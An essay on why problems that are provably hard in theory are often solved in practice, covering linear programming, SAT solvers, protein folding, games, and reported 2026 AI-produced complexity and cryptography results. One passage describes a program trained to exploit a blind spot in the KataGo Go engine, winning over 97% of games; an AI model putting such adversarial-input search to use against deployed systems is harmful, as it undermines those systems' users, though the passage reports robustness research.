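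The same combination of linear programming and splitting works for many other problems. Airlines schedule crews with integer linear programming, in which the quantities must be whole numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024), the running time that theory guarantees grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when each variable can only be 0 or 1. A problem with 1,000 such variables has about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Airlines find the software useful even though such a guarantee is worthless to them.

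### The simplex method

Linear programming is not NP-hard. Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1979, but most people kept using the older simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case. The simplex method is therefore a good test of whether bad worst cases matter in practice.

The allowed solutions of a linear program form a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each variable. If a best solution exists, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described squashed d-dimensional cubes on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ᵈ corners. For d = 50, at a million moves per second, this would take about 36 years. On ordinary problems, though, the method usually makes only a few times as many moves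 as there are constraints.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of this difference in 2001 with smoothed analysis. They let an adversary pick the worst possible linear program and then add a little random noise to its numbers. If T(x) is the running time on input x, g is the noise and σ is its size, the smoothed running time is

max over x of the average of T(x + σg)

Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has an expected running time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of random noise added to the input. Bad inputs like the Klee–Minty squashed cubes must therefore be so isolated that a small random change almost always produces an easy one, and real-world measurements always contain some noise. The model isn't perfectly realistic, because most of the numbers in a practical linear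 program are exactly zero, and the noise would change those too.

Noise can't explain every success. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking studied problems of choosing items or links to get the best total, and showed that noise makes such a problem easy exactly when it has an algorithm that is fast for small whole numbers. The problem of loading a lorry has such an algorithm, but the travelling salesman problem almost certainly doesn't, so something else must explain Concorde's success.

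### OpenAI's two claims about linear programming

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published two papers that bear on the simplex method, both written by an unnamed internal model. One concerns a question Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 about how many edges separate the two corners of a polytope that are furthest apart. He suggested that the number is never more than n − d, where n is the number of flat sides and d is the dimension. A square has four sides in two dimensions, so the limit is 4 − 2 = 2, and its opposite corners are two edges apart. For a cube the limit is 6 − 3 = 3, and its opposite corners are three edges apart.

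Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 43 dimensions, and the smallest dimension in which anyone has found one since is 19, according to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*. These examples exceed n − d by only a small percentage. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough, a question that became the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It was still open in July 2026, when Black and Xue (2026) studied a version limited to one special kind of path in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*.

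OpenAI's first paper claims that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. If so, on some polytopes even the shortest path between two corners is longer than any polynomial allows, and no rule for choosing edges could make the simplex method run in polynomial time. This applies only to the textbook method. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that real programs add many tricks, including small deliberate changes to the constraints, and that simplex methods with such changes do run in polynomial time. An AI system told her that the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Writing out that number at a million digits per second would take about 300,000 years.

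The second paper claims a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic operations in such an algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints, whereas in Khachiyan's algorithm it also grows with the number of digits in the input. Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century.

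The two claims are compatible because an algorithm doesn't have to follow edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) had already proved that short paths exist if they may also cut across the shape in certain other directions. It didn't provide a way to find those paths fast enough to solve Smale's problem.

At the end of November, the evidence for both claims came mainly from machine checking. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI had formalised key claims from both papers in Lean, but that neither paper had been peer reviewed and no mathematician had publicly checked the proofs. Huiberts believed the disproof because of the Lean certificate and had not read the proof. Kalai, who had led an online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, also accepted the result in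 *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), and wrote that a colleague was planning a seminar to study both papers.

A Lean certificate covers only the formal statement, which may be narrower than the paper's. In the matrix multiplication result that OpenAI published on the same day, the paper allows division, but the Lean proof covers only calculations without it, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

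Neither result changes much for an airline. The disproof concerns shapes that will never come up. The new algorithm, if correct, removes a dependence on the number of digits, but practical programs already store most numbers with a fixed number of digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm can also still be slow, and this one would have to beat software that engineers have improved for decades.

### Protein structure

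A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In a common simplified model, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, the chain lies on a grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling amino acids. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

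A forecaster could have taken these theorems as a sign that accurate prediction was far off, and scores from CASP seemed to support that view. In this contest, held every two years, groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its main measure, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

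| Contest | Best group's median score on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 (first AlphaFold) | just under 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 |

The second version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 over all proteins in the 2020 contest, including easier ones. Scores on the hardest proteins had barely improved in the decade before 2018, so a forecast that extrapolated them would have been as wrong as one based on the theorems.

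The theorems showing that protein folding is NP-hard are correct, but they are about finding the best fold for any possible sequence, including sequences that encode satisfiability formulas. Cells make only sequences that evolution has kept, and a protein that took years to fold would have been useless to the organism. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, yet many proteins of that size fold within seconds. So a physical process already solves these instances quickly, without trying every shape.

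AlphaFold didn't have to imitate that process either. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 known structures, and it compares a protein with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch. DeepMind found that accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. A forecast that AlphaFold would do equally well on sequences unlike any in nature would need separate evidence.

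### Chess and Go

The hardness results for chess and Go are stronger than NP-hardness. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position takes exponential time in chess generalized to boards of arbitrary size. John Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go under a common version of its rules. These results hold even if P = NP, because some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

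The hardness results for chess and Go concern boards of arbitrary size. They had no bearing on Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 or AlphaGo's over Lee Sedol, because a board of fixed size has only finitely many positions (roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ for chess and 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ for Go). The programs also needed only to make fewer serious mistakes than their opponents. A chess program can beat every human player even though nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a draw.

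A program can beat strong human players and still handle some positions badly. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any human. Its play was otherwise poor, but it drew KataGo into a type of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games.

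Airline scheduling software may never encounter the inputs its heuristics handle badly, because nobody designs schedules to defeat it. A forecast about a system that faces opponents has to allow for someone searching for such inputs.

### What makes real instances easier

Regular structure is probably the main reason that SAT solvers succeed on industrial formulas. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman looked for what they called backdoors, small sets of variables that, once set correctly, let a solver settle all the others by simple deductions. One formula about planning deliveries had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. A computer can try all 2¹² = 4,096 ways to set those 12 almost instantly. The solver isn't told in advance which 12 they are, but it tends to choose variables from recent conflicts, which may lead it to them.

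This explanation is more useful in hindsight than for forecasting. Researchers have found that features such as clusters of closely linked variables correlate with shorter running times, but none reliably predicts how long a solver will take on a new formula, so the only dependable way to find out is to run the solver.

For tours and timetables, it matters more that the answer doesn't have to be optimal. The Korean tour that Helsgaun found in an hour was within 0.09% of the best, but finding an optimal tour and proving it optimal took another three months. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden for which Helsgaun's first answer, in March 2003, was already optimal. By June, other researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter than his 855,597, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. They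 needed until May 2004 to prove that no shorter tour existed.

The collections that researchers test on also affect how easy the problems look. According to the University of Waterloo, only one of the 110 instances in the library that travelling salesman researchers use was designed to be hard, and none was designed to be easy. That makes the library a fair sample of the problems people found interesting, but not of everything they might want to solve. The SAT Competition's submission rules favour instances that some solver can finish. When a solver can't solve the formula for a chip, engineers describe the chip differently or split it up, so the formulas that remain in use are mostly those that solvers can handle.

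### Random formulas at 4.27 clauses per variable

Random formulas have no regular structure to exploit. Each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. The most important parameter is the number of clauses per variable, α.

A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the average number of satisfying assignments for n variables is

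2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn)

For n = 100, the average number of solutions is about 8 million at α = 4 and falls to 1 at α = 5.19. Large formulas become unsatisfiable well before that, at about α = 4.27, where the average for n = 100 is still around 200,000. The average stays high because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, while many have none. Physicists calculated the 4.27 threshold with methods that are not fully rigorous, and experiments agree with it.

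Experiments in the early 1990s found that formulas near this ratio are also the hardest to solve. Formulas with far fewer clauses have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, while those with far more lead to contradictions after a few guesses. Near 4.27 neither happens, and a solver may need hours to show that a formula with several hundred variables has no solution.

Finding solutions is easier than proving that there are none. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina described survey propagation, a method from statistical physics that can solve random formulas with a million variables at α = 4.2. But when it finds no solution, the formula may still have one. The question about 400 formulas in 2030 requires a checkable answer for each, so even a few unsatisfiable random formulas of moderate size could make it resolve to no.

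### Pigeons and holes

SAT solvers fail on some formulas whose answers are obvious to people. For example, if 21 pigeons go into 20 holes, at least one hole must hold two pigeons. A formula that encodes the opposite is tiny by industrial standards. It has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole. Of its clauses, 21 require every pigeon to be in some hole, and 4,200 require that no two pigeons share one.

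Each clause that a conflict-driven solver adds follows from earlier clauses by resolution, a rule that combines (X or Y) and (not X or Z) into (Y or Z). When the solver reports that there is no solution, it has in effect written a resolution proof, so it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof has, however well it guesses. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof for the pigeonhole formulas has exponential length. His theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that resolution proofs must also be exponentially long for almost all random formulas with enough clauses per variable.

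These theorems are more useful to a forecaster than NP-hardness in that they concern particular formulas and the method solvers use, but unlike NP-hardness, they don't apply to other methods. A program that can add up inequalities gets the answer at once, because 21 pigeons need at least 21 places and 20 holes provide at most 20. Some solvers can also introduce new variables, which Stephen Cook showed in 1976 is enough for a short proof.

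### The overlap gap

A similar barrier appears in finding good solutions to random problems. Suppose that some pairs of people in a large population have quarrelled at random, and we want the largest group in which no two people have quarrelled. When the population is very large and each person has many quarrels, the largest such group is about twice the size of those that known fast methods find. Richard Karp pointed out a gap of this kind in 1976, and nobody has closed it.

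David Gamarnik and others have explained such gaps by looking at how much two solutions overlap, or have in common. Many random problems have the overlap gap property, which means that any two very good solutions are either nearly the same or quite different.

An algorithm is stable if a small change in the problem causes only a small change in its answer. Such an algorithm can't always find very good solutions if any two of them agree on either more than 90% or less than 60% of the variables. Suppose it solves one random instance, which is then replaced bit by bit until nothing of the original is left, and the algorithm runs again after each change. The new answers agree almost completely with the first one at the start, but on only about half of the variables at the end, when the two instances are unrelated. Since each answer differs only slightly from the one before, some answer along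 the way must agree with the first on between 60% and 90% of the variables. Two very good solutions can't agree to that degree, so at least one of these two answers is not very good. The full argument requires this gap to hold between solutions to different instances along the way, which mathematicians have proved for several problems.

Many common methods, including simple kinds of local search, are stable in this sense, but some are not. Random systems of Håstad's odd-or-even equations also have an overlap gap, yet elimination solves them quickly. In 2024 Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm showed that finding the shortest path through certain random networks has an overlap gap too, though route planners find shortest paths easily. An overlap gap is therefore good evidence that familiar methods will fail, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of method will succeed.

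### Heuristics that AI systems learn or write

Since about 2015, researchers have trained neural networks to solve such problems directly. A network might learn from many random maps which links tend to belong to short tours, then build a tour for a new map. Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSPLIB 50-200*, a leaderboard of published results, lists nine such methods as of February 2026. Their tours for 50 to 200 cities were longer than Concorde's by what appears to be 0.46 to 3.93 per cent.

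Concorde can solve these instances exactly, usually within seconds, because they are small. Helsgaun's program found a tour within 0.09% of optimal on a problem at least 400 times as large. A network might be useful for solving many similar small problems quickly, but programs written by people still found clearly better tours in these comparisons. Networks trained on maps of one size or type also tend to do worse on others.

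AI systems have done better at improving code than at replacing it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It produced a short formula for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says the formula recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. That is valuable at Google's scale, but the gain is measured against Google's previous rule rather than the best possible scheduler.

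SATLUTION, which reportedly beat the winners of the 2025 SAT Competition, applied the same idea to solvers that people had written. If its changes only improve how a solver chooses its guesses, the solver still produces resolution proofs, and Haken's theorem still applies. An AI system could avoid that limit by adding a method that counts, as some human programmers have done. A forecaster who expects AI-written solvers to fail on pigeonhole formulas is therefore assuming that they will keep relying on resolution alone, which complexity theory does not require.

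## How firm are the assumptions behind hardness results?

Most hardness results have the form "if A is true, no algorithm can do X quickly", where A is unproved. Haken's theorem about pigeonhole formulas is one of the few that need no unproved assumption. A forecast that relies on a conditional result also depends on A. Until autumn 2026, the main evidence for these assumptions was that researchers had looked for fast algorithms for decades and found none. AI systems have since produced claimed proofs of some assumptions and claimed refutations of others.

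### Gasarch's polls

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P does not equal NP, 9 thought it does, and most of the others gave no opinion. In 2019, 88% of 124 respondents thought P does not equal NP, as did 99% of those Gasarch counted as experts.

Confidence rose less than these figures suggest. Of the 70 people who took a side in 2002, 87% chose P ≠ NP, almost the same share as in 2019. Gasarch also asked when someone would settle the question, and in each poll more than half of respondents expected an answer before 2100.

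The polls are weak evidence about whether P equals NP, because the respondents had read the same papers and knew of the same failed attempts. A hundred of them agreeing is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent checks.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would still allow an algorithm that solves satisfiability with n variables in 2^(√n) steps. For 400 variables, that would be about a million steps, while trying every assignment would take roughly 10¹²⁰. To exclude such algorithms, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Williams's *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* defines the ETH as the assumption that there is a fixed c > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT has a running time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn).

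The strong version of the hypothesis implies that no single improvement on 2ⁿ, such as 2^(0.99n), is possible for every fixed clause length. In January 2026, *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* called this "a well-accepted hypothesis". It also noted that researchers had beaten brute force on several other problems that people once thought required it.

OpenAI announced its refutation of the ETH nine months later. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the algorithm counts the solutions of formulas with any fixed clause length in subexponential time, which would also refute the strong version. An internal model found the proof on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. The Lean version has a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz. Within hours of OpenAI's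 announcement, Anthropic announced that its own model had reached an almost identical proof, also on 16 October, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading the outside review. They warned against taking their involvement as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. The choice of reviewers drew criticism because, a day earlier, an advisory panel of mathematicians had recommended that companies not pick reviewers in advance. Williams had doubted the ETH for years, while Paturi was surprised, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. When the result was announced, no person had analysed the whole proof. By late November other researchers were treating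 the refutation as correct and building on it, though this does not amount to a completed review.

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The theorems in these papers are still correct as "if" statements, but if the ETH is false, they establish nothing about how hard the problems are.

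Refuting a hardness assumption removes the support for limits derived from it, but doesn't necessarily produce faster algorithms. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that, under the strong hypothesis, no algorithm can find the fewest edits that turn one string of n letters into another in much less than n² steps. For two stretches of DNA with a million letters each, n² is 10¹² steps. If the refutation of the hypothesis holds, a much faster method might exist, or n² might still be the limit for a reason nobody has found.

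For some other problems, the refutation does supply an algorithm. Suppose we want to colour a map of n regions red, green and blue so that neighbours always differ. We can write this as a formula with 3n variables, one for each region and colour. Each region needs one clause requiring it to have at least one of the colours, and each border needs three clauses to prevent its two regions from being both red, both green or both blue. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT therefore gives one for colouring maps.

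Neither consequence matters yet to people who use SAT solvers. A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to be useful. For example, one that takes 2^(1000n/log₂ n) steps would be faster than trying every assignment only on formulas with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. Interia reports that the new method has very limited practical effect for now.

The refutation should also lower confidence in P ≠ NP a little, because the ETH would be false if P equalled NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he went from 97% to 95%. By comparison, someone who gave P ≠ NP a 97% chance and the ETH an 80% chance, and then learned only that the ETH is false, should fall to (97 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 85%. Aaronson's drop may be smaller because he trusted the ETH less to begin with, or because he sees nothing in the new algorithm that could lead to polynomial time.

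### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose everyone in a town must pick a number from 0 to 999. Each rule fixes the difference between two people's numbers, such as "B's number is A's plus 17", with counting starting again at 0 after 999. Once A has a number, the rule allows only one number for B, which is why computer scientists call this kind of problem a unique game. If all the rules are compatible, an algorithm can easily satisfy them by giving one person any number and using the rules to work out everyone else's.

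This method fails if even 1% of the rules are wrong, because each wrong rule makes the numbers derived from it wrong. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, if there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once from games in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same for every other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

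Many approximation limits depend on Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Max-Cut, for example, is the problem of splitting people into two teams so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible end up on opposite sides. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum on average. If Khot's conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

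Experts disagreed about the conjecture much more than about P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in 2006 that a proof would come by 2011, and in 2016 that it would come by 2026. In January 2026 he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years.

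OpenAI's October release included a claimed proof of Khot's conjecture. According to the abstracts collected in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), the proof converts 3-SAT formulas into unique games with the required gap. The release also contains proofs of the limits for Max-Cut and for vertex cover, the problem about street junctions. These don't use Khot's conjecture, so an error in the conjecture's proof wouldn't affect them.

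OpenAI published a Lean formalisation, but a day after the release hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without an AI system's help. Lance Fortnow, who writes a blog with Gasarch, later had Claude produce a clearer version. Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people encoding the wrong theorem, and he cites three researchers who argue that a Lean formalisation doesn't match the written proof. Aaronson dismisses such small mismatches. If the formal theorem matches the conjecture, the conjecture is true even if the written proof takes a different approach or contains a mistake.

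Programs that use Goemans and Williamson's algorithm will work as well as before, and on many inputs they find much more than 87.8% of the maximum. The change concerns guarantees. Previously, P ≠ NP alone was known to rule out only vertex-cover guarantees of up to about 1.4 times the minimum. If OpenAI's proof is right, P ≠ NP rules out every guarantee below 2, so anyone who forecasts that an AI system will find a polynomial-time method with a guarantee of 1.9 is also forecasting that P equals NP.

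### VP and VNP

A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For n rows, each is a sum of n! products, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent need about 20 million steps, and that number grows roughly as 2ⁿ.

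In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no shortcut of this kind exists for the permanent. Formally, he conjectured that VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of polynomials computable with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains both VP and the permanent. Researchers have long regarded the conjecture as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic's result is that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both exceed every polynomial once n is large enough, but only just. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, they come to:

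| Rows in the matrix | Anthropic's lower bound | OpenAI's lower bound | Best known methods (about 2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3 million steps | 200,000 steps | 10³⁰⁸ steps |
| about 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ steps | 5 × 10¹² steps | more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps |

A matrix with 1,024 rows has about a million entries, so Anthropic's bound amounts to three steps per entry, and OpenAI's to less than one. Neither bound would rule out a practical method at that size. The theorem establishes what happens as matrices grow without limit, but leaves a very large gap between the lower bounds and the best known methods.

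Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and comes with some 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Root.cz reports that three independently written programs have checked the formal proof. However, Anthropic acknowledged at release that no human mathematician had checked the work.

Progress on this problem was uneven. One measure of the permanent's difficulty is the size of the smallest determinant that can express it. For years, mathematicians could prove only that this size grows at least as fast as n². OpenAI's October release raised the bound to n³. Seven weeks later, the two companies had proved that the size exceeds every polynomial, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from the exponents 2 and 3.

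In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explained that the result doesn't imply P ≠ NP because a circuit restricted to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than an ordinary computer, which can also inspect the digits of the numbers. He concluded that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had already raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true from 95% to 96%.

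Fortnow and Aaronson both expect P and NP to differ, but they disagree about when a proof will arrive. Fortnow expects a longer wait because nobody has a technique that can handle the full power of ordinary computation. That is a serious obstacle, though the lack of a known technique would also have counted against a proof of VP ≠ VNP a week earlier. Aaronson expects a proof sooner because of the pace of recent results, which may not carry over to a harder problem.

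### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows more slowly than the textbook method's n³, and by 2026 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, but he saw no strong argument for it. OpenAI claims the exponent is 9/4, based on an algorithm in its October release and the 24 November proof that no algorithm can have a smaller exponent.

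| Exponent | Where it comes from | Steps for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Textbook method | 10¹² |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 2.37 | Best method before October 2026 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's claimed optimum | 10⁹ |
| 2 | What many experts expected | 10⁸ |

If the result is right, 2.37 was not close to the limit, but extending the falling exponents towards 2 was too optimistic. The lower bound surprised Aaronson more than the algorithm did, because he had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. The Lean proof covers only calculations without division. The new exponent doesn't affect programs in use yet, since they mostly rely on the textbook method or close relatives of it, chosen for their small constant factors.

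The same day's release included a similar pair of results for the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a signal into frequencies. The standard method takes about n·log n steps. OpenAI claims that n·√(log n) is possible and, for a certain type of circuit, essentially optimal. For a signal with a million points, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method could be at most about 4.5 times faster unless it also has a smaller constant factor.

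### Lattice cryptography

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the public-key encryption that most of the internet has relied on. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

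One such problem is solving linear equations when each equation contains a small random error. If the equations were exact, a computer could quickly find 512 unknowns by elimination, given enough equations. But elimination magnifies the errors until they hide the answer, and nobody knows a fast method that avoids this.

A table of coefficients for 512 equations in 512 unknowns has 262,144 entries, which take a lot of space to store. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, builds its table from four blocks, each completely determined by 256 numbers, so 1,024 numbers are enough. Cryptographers call lattices with this kind of regularity structured. The regularity makes the schemes practical, but it also gives attackers patterns they could try to exploit, which random coefficients would not.

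Designers had argued that the structure hadn't helped attackers so far. The official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, stated that the best known attacks made no use of it (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, June 2026). This accurately described the attacks people had found, but it didn't prove that no attack could exploit the structure.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems that is asymptotically faster than any earlier method. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, if the lattices grow in a particular way, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows like 2 to some power of log n. Cryptographers had expected exponential time, which grows far faster.

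The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published an assessment the same day. Anthropic had shown the findings to several of its members on 16 November. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) gives the fullest summary. The group found that, at the sizes people use, the algorithm needs far more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards.

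The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ operations, a 36-digit number. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to three reviewers, the necessary quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

An asymptotically faster attack can thus be slower at every size that people use. How designers enlarge the scheme also matters. If they make each block bigger by raising n, the new algorithm shows that security against quantum computers grows much more slowly than cryptographers believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and use more blocks for higher security, so the asymptotic result doesn't cover them, though a designer who had planned to move to larger blocks would have to reconsider.

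Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA "two of the strongest public key algorithms available", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). But the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which need much larger keys. This reading seems reasonable, because the case for structured lattices depended partly on nobody having found a way to exploit the structure, and there is now a way, though only at impractical sizes.

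The review group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements could noticeably reduce the number of operations needed to break the real standards. Getting from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations down to 2¹²⁸ would require halving the number 872 times. The group also mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and are slightly subexponential. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the ETH, a result about logical formulas, and appeared within about a month of it.

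A less dramatic result from July came closer to practical sizes. Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had halved the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. If a scheme has an effective key size of 128 bits, halving it reduces an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. No deployed system was at risk because HAWK was only a candidate, but a reduction that large can disqualify a scheme. The November result, by contrast, left the standards in place.

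Anthropic formalised its main claims in Lean, and outside cryptographers read drafts. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because the machines it needs don't exist. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits raised this difficulty in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a correct proof also doesn't settle the consequences for security, because weakening an assumption is different from breaking a scheme built on it.

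The review group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations. It also recommended using the highest security level each application allows, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. These measures make sense for anyone who must rely on an unproved assumption.

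### Rumours of unpublished results

Days before the lattice papers appeared, Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back important cryptographic results, but much less sure what they were. In a later post, *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) says he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger deployed systems, a description that fits the lattice papers. He had also heard rumours of results that would endanger deployed systems, but had no specific information about those. He takes the rumours seriously because earlier ones about mathematical results at the companies had turned out to be true.

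On 2 December three US agencies stated that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* notes that the government hasn't identified the discoveries behind its statement or confirmed whether they go beyond Anthropic's papers. The wording is equally compatible with a narrow or distant threat and with no threat beyond what Anthropic has published, so it is no reason to put a high probability on a secret break.

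### When an assumption falls or becomes a theorem

Suppose that in January 2026 a sceptic cited the ETH to predict that no AI system would find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT that year. The forecast depended on both the chance that the ETH was false and the chance that, if it was, someone would find such an algorithm within the year. If these were 10% and 5%, the probability of a discovery was 10% × 5% = 0.5%. Doubling the chance that the ETH was false raises this to 1%. If that chance stays at 10% but the chance of finding an existing algorithm rises to 50%, because AI systems can search so much faster, the result is 5%. The sceptic therefore needed to estimate both chances, especially since AI changed the second one more.

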